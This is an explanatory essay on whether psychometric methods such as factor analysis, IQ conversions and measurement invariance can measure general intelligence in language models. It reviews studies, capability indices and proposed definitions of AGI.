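A perfect score on Mensa Norway's puzzles would be evidence of a model's general intelligence if models that solve such puzzles also tended to do well on other mental tests. People's scores follow this pattern, which is the basis of the general factor, g. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. To look for a similar factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of questions, as a subtest.

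### How to extract one factor from a table

Suppose a few hundred people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

The simplest explanation is that each person has some level of g and that each test depends on g to some degree. That degree is the test's loading. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so three correlations are enough to work out a loading:

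(vocabulary loading)² = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

The vocabulary loading is therefore 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory, and these four numbers reproduce the whole table. For example, puzzles and memory should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and they do. Real tables never fit this neatly, so software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the table, and the researcher adds a second factor if a single factor leaves too much unexplained.

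Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that goes with g, here 64 per cent for vocabulary and 25 per cent for memory. The average over the four tests is 43.5 per cent, which researchers call the variance explained by the factor. In people, g usually explains 40 to 50 per cent. The rest reflects narrower abilities, features of single tests, or chance.

Many studies of models instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. This method also counts variation specific to one test, so it gives higher figures. For the table above, the first component explains 57 per cent of the variation.

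### 591 models on twelve tests

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share their models. Many were slight variations on one another, so the researchers removed near-duplicates with a clustering program, and then models of the same size with similar names. This left 591 models.

They chose twelve tests to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Nine of the tests came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The other three were GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene; and Winogrande, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words.

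All 66 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73. The general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, far more than in people. A set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading on it, 0.96. The four broad abilities did not show up as separate factors. The only smaller factor combined reading with specialist knowledge.

Some of the individual correlations are odd. The three specialist tests, on subjects as different as medical genetics and marketing, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they ranked models almost identically. Yet the same models did not necessarily do well on two tests of the same subject. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. Models averaged 33 and 31 per cent on these, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but correcting for the tests' limited reliability raises the correlation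 only to 0.44.

Ilić and Gignac think the general factor is stronger in models than in people partly because tests for models have more questions and models don't get tired, so random error weakens the correlations less. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of memory, speed or spatial ability. But narrowness can't fully explain the stronger factor, since people's scores on the verbal Wechsler subtests, another narrow set, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

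Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. The correlation between those scores and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was 0.54, so size accounted for about 29% of the variation in scores. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly after that.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. The question remains open partly because the test problems may not have been new to the models, and because none of the twelve tests measured fluid reasoning well. They also mention a stricter test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new battery, and the computer would have to take it without any data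 or programs added for the occasion.

### One factor, two or eight

Later studies used other models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed results collected by Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the factor across generations of models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) included a wider range of tasks, such as summarising news, reading contracts and judging ethical questions.

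| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor with 66% of the variance, plus one smaller factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first principal component with 90% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eight factors |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to cover 85 per cent of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor alone would not have met that threshold either. Maimon and colleagues describe their count of eight factors as a compromise rather than the one correct number.

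Which factors appear also depends on the tests, because a factor can only appear if several of them draw on it. *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one, and suggests that tests for models may not yet be diverse enough for this kind of analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise treats its single factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A strong general factor can therefore mean that the models have a broad ability or that the tests are too similar.

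The scoring scale can also affect how dominant a general factor appears. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, analysed 19 reasoning tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns regards this factor as a stand-in for model size and proposes a statistical model that takes size into account and also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, flattening near 0 and 100 per cent. In that model, the two largest factors have 41 and 36 per cent. With the curve but without size, they had 41 and 37 per cent. The change of scale therefore accounts for most of the drop from 72 per cent, and the dominant factor may have come partly from treating raw percentages as evenly spaced.

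Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since models began to reason at length before answering. On four tests, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among the next group, and 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. The last group contained only four models. With so few, the first component would explain roughly 60 per cent of the variance by chance even if the four tests were unrelated, so the 64 per cent figure is compatible with a strong factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer calls such results provisional.

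He also subtracted the first component from the five-test scores. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Arithmetic explains most of this pattern, which could otherwise suggest a trade-off between specialised abilities. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to about zero, and five scores that add up to zero correlate at about −0.25 on average. The remaining positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

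Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker first component, which explained about half the variance, and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

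### Size, date and family resemblance

None of these studies gave tests to a random sample of unrelated models. Suppose skill at translation has nothing to do with skill at geometry, but developers improve both every year. Models from 2023 average 40 per cent on each test and models from 2026 average 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each year. Among models of the same year the two scores are unrelated. If a researcher pools equal numbers from both years, they correlate at

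20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.80

because each year's average is 20 points from the overall average. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

To check how much of his factor came from release dates, Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from every test. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time explains part of the factor but not most of it, at least in these 19 models. However, removing a straight-line trend doesn't remove the effects of sudden jumps or of differences between rich and poor developers.

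When Kearns similarly controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters, the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Unlike a later release date, more parameters can by themselves make a model better. If large models do better at everything because they can learn more complex patterns, size is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for it. This reasoning does not hold if developers also give their large models more data and more practice on the popular benchmarks, as they have good reason to do.

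Many models are also relatives. Developers often take an existing base model, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral 7B, and train it a little further. Ilić and Gignac's last filter compared names, so two descendants of the same base with quite different names would both survive it. Suppose 600 models belong to 30 families of 20, and family membership accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in scores. A standard formula gives the number of unrelated models that would provide equally precise information about the average score:

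600 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 37

Similarity between models in the same family makes the correlations much less certain than a sample of 600 suggests, though not necessarily higher. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. This suggests that their results don't depend heavily on their choice of filter, but the larger samples add few new families.

### One factor without one ability

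Even a perfect sample would not settle what the factor is. Thomson objected to Spearman that a general factor can appear without a general ability. In a simple example, each test uses a random 60 of 100 small, independent processes. Two tests then share 36 processes on average, and if all processes matter equally, their scores correlate at 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. Every pair of tests has about the same correlation, so factor analysis finds a single factor that explains 60 per cent of the variance, even though no single ability is used in all the tests. The processes that two tests share are mostly different from those that two other tests share.

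Language models' scores might share a general factor because most benchmarks require the same skills in different proportions: understanding a question in English, following formatting instructions, recalling facts and keeping track of intermediate results. A developer who improved any of these would raise scores on many tests.

Krakauer lists another explanation from human psychology, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier, so reading and vocabulary become correlated over the years even though they began as separate skills. Krakauer also distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on everything. Under both mutualism and Thomson's account, psychometric g exists but has no single cause. The correlations between test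 scores fit all of these theories, for both models and people.

General intelligence in the everyday sense also depends on how high the scores are, which factor analysis does not measure. Ilić and Gignac's 591 models averaged 49 per cent over the twelve tests, but the factor would have been exactly as strong if every score had been 20 points lower. Conversely, a group of equally brilliant models would show no general factor, because there would be no differences to correlate. Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations instead of for human-level ability. That is consistent with how psychologists use g, but it means that quite weak models can have artificial general intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) instead recommends that researchers stop ranking models by intelligence, because no field has agreed on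 what the word means.

### Prediction without an explanation

A factor can be useful even if nobody knows its cause. Doctors used body temperature to recognise illness long before they understood fever. In people, g predicts school results and job performance whether Spearman or Thomson was right about its cause.

Some evidence suggests that factors also help predict models' scores on other tests. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used these to predict the highest fifth of scores on the missing task. These predictions were much more accurate than predictions from model size alone, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 3.56. A method based on principal components had an error of 1.47, which was not significantly worse than 1.16. Epoch AI found that, across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between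 benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in another fairly well.

The reason scores rise together matters for predicting performance on really new tasks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but on a task that no developer has worked on, a higher general score would bring a better result only in the deep world.

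Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding and office tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A more direct test would be to write a benchmark for some unusual skill, keep it out of training data, and see whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what labs have trained models on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

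### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this shared dimension into one number per model. A plain average of test scores would not work, because models take different tests, and old tests become too easy and give way to new ones. Epoch AI instead estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula from an earlier version of the index:

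expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model at 160 should score 73 per cent and one at 170 should score 88 per cent. Software adjusts the values for all models and benchmarks together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones.

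The index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model, A, and a newer one, B, both took an old exam, and B and a still newer model, C, both took a harder exam. B's scores on the two exams show how much harder the second one is. Comparing A with C then depends on the assumption that both exams measure one ability, which is why the general factor matters to the index.

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability. However, the ECI has no human norm group. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a model's score of 150 is not comparable to a person's IQ of 150, even though the numbers look alike. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

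*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied with Fable 5.2. An earlier analysis had given GPT-6 Astra 166. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. Small gaps between scores are also uncertain. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90 per cent interval of 145.3 to 148.5.

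A developer can also raise a model's ECI by training it for the benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee good work, since the two models at the top of the index were among those that fell short in Hong's test of real work.

### How AI IQ converts benchmarks into an IQ

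The website AI IQ, created by the American engineer and investor Ryan Shea, goes further and expresses benchmark results as an estimated human IQ. VentureBeat described its method in May 2026. The site sorts twelve benchmarks into four kinds of reasoning:

- **abstract:** ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2
- **mathematical:** two parts of FrontierMath, the school contest AIME and ProofBench
- **programming:** Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified and SciCode
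- **academic:** Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and GPQA Diamond

A separate curve converts each benchmark score into an IQ, and the model's overall IQ is the plain average of the four kinds:

IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) ÷ 4

Shea set the curves by hand, with a lower maximum IQ for benchmarks that are easier or more likely to have leaked into training data. A model with missing results gets a lower score, so a company gains nothing by leaving out a weak result. In mid-May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132 and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 131 each.

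These precautions are sensible, but the conversion to IQ is the weak point. No representative sample of people has taken these twelve benchmarks. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so such a sample could hardly show which score corresponds to an IQ of 130 and which to 140. Shea's curves therefore reflect his own judgement of how impressive each score is. One critic quoted by VentureBeat complained that the site does not explain how he created or checked the curves. The site shows their shapes but has not published the data or exact formulas.

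AI IQ also averages IQs, which is not how psychologists combine subtests. Scoring 130 on each of four subtests that correlate at 0.5 is rarer than scoring 130 on one of them. Across people, the average of the four scores has a standard deviation of about 11.9 points instead of 15, so the combined IQ is 100 + 15 × (30 ÷ 11.9) = 138, whereas AI IQ would give 130. By this standard the site's scores for the best models are too low, but because its curves are hand-drawn, it is doubtful that this correction would make them more accurate.

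The site acknowledges a bias in its other main score, an "EQ" for emotional intelligence. Half of it comes from a test that a Claude model marks, which could favour Anthropic's models. AI IQ therefore subtracts 200 points from those models' results on that test, which uses a scale like that of chess ratings, before converting them. VentureBeat doesn't report how Shea arrived at 200.

### Two models with the same composite

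Most critics of AI IQ object to the single number itself. "AI is far too jagged," one of them wrote, meaning that models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look easier. Consider two imaginary models:

| | Abstract | Mathematical | Programming | Academic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 150 | 150 | 110 | 110 | 130 |
| Model Y | 110 | 110 | 150 | 150 | 130 |

If a model's IQ is the average of its scores on four subtests, two models can have the same IQ even though one scores 40 points higher on programming. Their IQs would not help a software company choose between them. The average would be a good summary if the four scores were usually close together, as they often are in people. If two subtests correlate at 0.5, only about one person in 130 has scores on them that differ by 40 points or more.

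Real differences between leading models are smaller than this but follow the same pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the general ECI with versions that use only benchmarks from one field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In mathematics GPT-6 Astra set a record with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The general index therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order for anyone who mainly needs a model for programming. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software than their general scores suggest, while their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking.

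Ratings based on users' votes lose the same kind of information. Maimon and colleagues found two models with almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, 1322 and 1316, whose scores on the eight factors differed substantially. They recommend choosing a model by its profile, which they estimate from a small subset of the 44 tasks to avoid running them all. The profile is more useful than an average, provided the user knows which of the eight skills the job requires.

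## Whether a human intelligence test measures the same thing in a model

A profile of scores is more informative than an average, but each score still has to be interpreted. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so even a reading of zero would not mean it was dead. In their view, an IQ test will produce a score for a language model whether or not the model has the trait that the test measures in people.

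One argument, first published in 2025, starts from how psychologists make a test. They decide which trait to measure and in whom, write items that should reflect it, and give the items to a sample of that population. They then use factor analysis to check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts, replace items that do not fit, and try again. After that, they can read a score as a level of the trait, but only for people from the same population. The SAT, for example, is meant for older adolescents, so nobody would use it to assess young children.

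A language model does not belong to any population that psychologists have sampled. The test items may reflect intelligence differently in models than in humans, or models may not have the trait at all. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as a measurement of the human trait before anyone has validated the test on models.

### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues describe each item on a test with a simple equation:

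Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

- Xᵢ is the test-taker's score on item i.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test-taker's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly.
- λᵢ is the item's loading, the number of points by which the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit.
- αᵢ is the intercept, the expected score of a test-taker whose trait level is zero.
- εᵢ is random error, such as a lucky guess or a slip.

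Suppose a person and a model both score 3 on an item, and ignore the error. If α = 0 and λ = 1 for people, the person's trait level is 3. If α = 2 and λ = 0.5 for models, then 3 = 2 + 0.5ξ, so the model's trait level is 2. Using the human values to interpret the model's score would overestimate its trait level by one unit.

Interpreting a model's score as if it were a person's can also underestimate the model's trait level. A score of 5 implies a trait level of 5 in a person but 6 in a model, and the two interpretations agree only at a score of 4. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every model's score would therefore not correct the error.

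Digit Span may have a high intercept and a low loading for models. They can copy the digits from the prompt, so nearly any model may score well, however good its memory is otherwise.

In 1993, the psychometrician William Meredith gave the general condition for a test to work the same way in a group as in everyone else:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, y is any trait level and g is the group. If the condition holds, a test-taker's group adds no information about the score beyond what the trait level provides. The example does not meet the condition, because a person with a trait level of 3 should score 3 and a model with the same level should score 3.5.

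Some comparisons require only metric invariance, which means that the loadings are the same in both groups but the intercepts may differ. If people and models both had a loading of 1 but had different intercepts, a one-point gain in score would reflect the same gain in the trait for both. A researcher could then compare how much people and models improve with practice, but could not tell from their scores which of them has more of the trait.

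Researchers cannot estimate α or λ from a single model's score. They need scores from many test-takers, and it is unclear who the others should be. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few base models. They also leave open whether to treat one model as an individual or, since its answers vary, as a population.

Invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in different test-takers, is doubtful even between two models. The MMLU exam has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so one extra percentage point in law raises the total almost six times as much as one in chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on law, but hardly anyone would say this made it more intelligent.

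### A personality item in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a personality questionnaire, not an intelligence test. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks how far test-takers agree that they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60² = 36 per cent of the variation in answers. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire a hundred times and found a loading of 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The item's loading on neuroticism was almost the same, at 0.24.

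This is one item and one model from 2023. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time. More seriously, the 470 people had different personalities, whereas the hundred runs came from one model and differed only by chance. One person's answers to the questionnaire on a hundred different days might not show the usual five personality traits either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they also found no invariance when they told a model to play different people, which partly answers the objection.

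Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, got a more favourable result with a questionnaire about shopping recommendations. The answers of four older models generally met the usual statistical criteria for validity. But each model could see its earlier answers when it gave the next one. A model that has just called the recommendations useful will probably call them useful again, so the method may have produced some of the consistency.

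Neither result applies directly to an IQ test, because personality items, unlike IQ items, have no right answers. A model that answers "agree strongly" to everything gets 5 out of 5 on extraversion for "I am talkative" but 1 for "I am quiet", because agreeing with the second counts against extraversion. Its average is 3, close to the human average, even though its answers don't depend on the questions. No such trick will solve all 35 of Mensa Norway's puzzles. Unlike a human-looking personality profile, a high score on an ability test therefore shows that a model can do something.

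The test still needs to be checked for models, since they may solve the puzzles in a way that has little to do with the trait behind people's scores. Researchers could give the same puzzles to many people and many models, then compare those with equal totals. Suppose that among test-takers who solve 25 puzzles, 80 per cent of the people but only 30 per cent of the models solve puzzle 12. That puzzle works differently in the two groups, which psychologists call differential item functioning. Researchers could drop one or two such puzzles, but if most of the puzzles were like this, a total of 25 would not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. NIST found that the difficulty of science questions for models was only weakly related to the question writers' ratings, which hints that many items might fail such a check.

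### Jagged intelligence and the general factor

In people, one ability is a guide to others, so someone with an excellent vocabulary is probably above average at reasoning too. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that this inference fails for AI because its abilities are so uneven. She adds that tests for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet.

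Mitchell's argument seems to conflict with the general factor across models, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But a correlation only describes which models are ahead of which. Consider three imaginary models:

| | Vocabulary IQ | Picture-puzzle IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 130 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 140 | 55 |
| Model 3 | 150 | 60 |

The models' vocabulary and picture-puzzle scores correlate perfectly. But if the two tests correlate at 0.5 in people, people with Model 3's vocabulary score would average about 125 on the picture puzzles, whereas Model 3 scored 60. Someone who knew only the vocabulary scores could rank the models correctly on the picture puzzles but would badly misjudge how they compare with people. GPT-4o's Wechsler scores in 2024 had a similar gap between words and pictures.

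Mitchell's claim is therefore too strong if it means that one skill never predicts another in AI. But it does hold for the inference people are likely to draw from an IQ score, that a model can do what a person with the same score could do. That inference needs separate evidence from models, and the evidence can go out of date quickly because newer models have closed some of the gaps.

### Strange intelligence

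In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence, which follows the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, from strange intelligence, which does not. A strange intelligence might be superhuman in one field and subhuman in another, or combine brilliant insights with odd mistakes in the same field. They expect AI to be strange in this sense.

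Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many different goals in many different environments. They argue that any way of weighting the countless possible goals and environments to get one number is arbitrary. People do badly in most conceivable environments, such as the deep sea, and cannot communicate by echolocation as dolphins do. A scale built from the tasks that people happen to care about will favour people.

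A high IQ score does not show that a model has broad abilities, because puzzle-solving may go with other abilities in people but need not in models. Nor does a silly mistake, such as miscounting the letters in a word, show that a model lacks general intelligence, since every intelligent system finds some tasks surprisingly hard. Enthusiasts who quote IQ scores and sceptics who quote miscounted letters both assume that one task is as informative about a model as it would be about a person.

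The argument against a single scale does not apply when one system does better than another at every task, as when a new model improves on its predecessor across the board. The better system then ranks higher on any reasonable scale, however the tasks are weighted. The choice of weights matters when each system is better at some tasks, which is usually the case when researchers compare a model with a person.

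### An IQ study with unreliable data

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) appears to prove by experiment that human tests do not work on models. Reddy gave models questions on four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model and marked every answer twice. The first method gave credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, while the second used a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer contained the right idea. Over 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, and Reddy concludes that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with this kind of AI.

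The data are too inconsistent to support that conclusion. The table shows the judge's marks, as percentages, for two of the models:

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 79 | 46 |
| Crystallised knowledge | 62 | 27 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 86 | 46 |
| Reading and writing | 80 | 0 |
| Reported IQ | 85 | 99 |

Claude 3 Opus did much better than the other model on all four abilities but got the lower IQ. Reddy's formula cannot produce that result if both models answered the same questions and he used the same norms for both. He reports no human mean or standard deviation for the questions, so readers cannot recalculate the IQs. Four of the eight IQs are exactly 85, 100 or 115, and each of these is identical under two statistical methods. Real measurements would hardly ever fall so exactly on the average or one standard deviation from it.

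The abstract also gives exact-match accuracy on crystallised knowledge as close to zero, but the next sentence gives it as 100 per cent for every model. The paper explains the gap between exact-match and judge scores with the example of a model that answers in a full sentence about Paris when the expected answer is "Paris", which fails the exact match but satisfies the judge. The results for crystallised knowledge show the opposite pattern. The printed instructions award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers, presumably by mistake. The paper claims nine models, but its list includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice.

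Reddy also calculates that eight models would all get perfect marks on 50 questions by chance only once in 10¹²⁰ attempts, and treats this as proof that the framework fails. The calculation assumes that each model was guessing, with a 50% chance of getting each question right. If the questions were easy, eight perfect scores would not be surprising. The Paris example does show that a marking rule written for people may reject a model's correct but wordy answer, but an evaluator can fix this by asking for a short reply.

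### A test with no human reference

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop traits and tests specifically for AI. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) object that IQ-style measures are built around people. Their test avoids human norms altogether and is based on algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that produces it.

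In some tasks, a model is given a sequence of numbers and has to write a formula or program that generates it. For 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 2,000, a good answer is a short program that doubles each counting number. A program that just prints the thousand numbers reproduces the sequence but doesn't show that the model has grasped the rule. As the sequences became more complex, the models' programs got longer and less structured.

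The newest versions of leading models often scored lower than their predecessors. Either those models got worse at finding rules, or the test measures something other than the abilities developers have been improving. It is hard to tell which, because the test has no human scale or link to practical work. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not capture all aspects of human thinking.

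### A definition of general intelligence based on human tests

The case for human tests begins with this lack of a reference. People are the only generally accepted example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent a century working out which abilities it includes. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use that work to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Their co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of the CHC model. (Another, Olawale Salaudeen, also signed the paper by Sühr and colleagues.)

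McGrew had listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
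| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Memory storage covers tasks such as recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation. Retrieval includes not making up facts, and both models scored zero out of four on that.

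One advantage of a fixed list of domains is that a developer cannot pick the ones in which its model does well, because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, earlier psychological theory determined all ten. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and still scored only 57 overall. The list also revealed the model's zero for memory storage, which an exam like MMLU could not have shown. Unlike personality items, most of the tasks have clearly right or wrong answers.

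The theory did not determine how to adapt the tests to AI, how to weight them or what deserves full marks, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide. They describe 100 per cent as the level of a highly proficient, well-educated person, but do not derive it from a sample of such people. Anyone can give the tasks and mark the answers, so two careful graders may reach different totals.

### Equal weights and old scores

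Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let strength in one domain offset a crippling weakness in another. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed gets nine points even if it cannot retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises plain averaging on similar grounds. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They note that a model with no long-term memory could score 90 overall and still be severely impaired, so they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

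Other formulas have drawbacks too. A geometric mean multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide all the progress between them. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that choosing any one formula is partly arbitrary.

The scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* discusses how large an advance is needed in each domain where those two models lost points, but does not rescore newer models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs inside software built for long tasks. Because later models can do more with picture puzzles and unfamiliar games, 57 is almost certainly too low for the best models of late 2026,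 but no published total shows by how much.

In September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The ten-domain definition has obvious faults, but with it someone can at least check such a claim and say which part is wrong.

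### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), addresses the missing human sample. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

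An evaluation has three stages:

1. The AI system takes many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, vary in format and difficulty, and have been checked by an independent party.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. The evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty and report ten percentiles.

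This design addresses several objections to AI IQ scores. The human sample takes the same tasks under the same conditions as the model, so nobody has to extend a norm table or draw a curve by hand. The design also has no total score that could hide a weakness.

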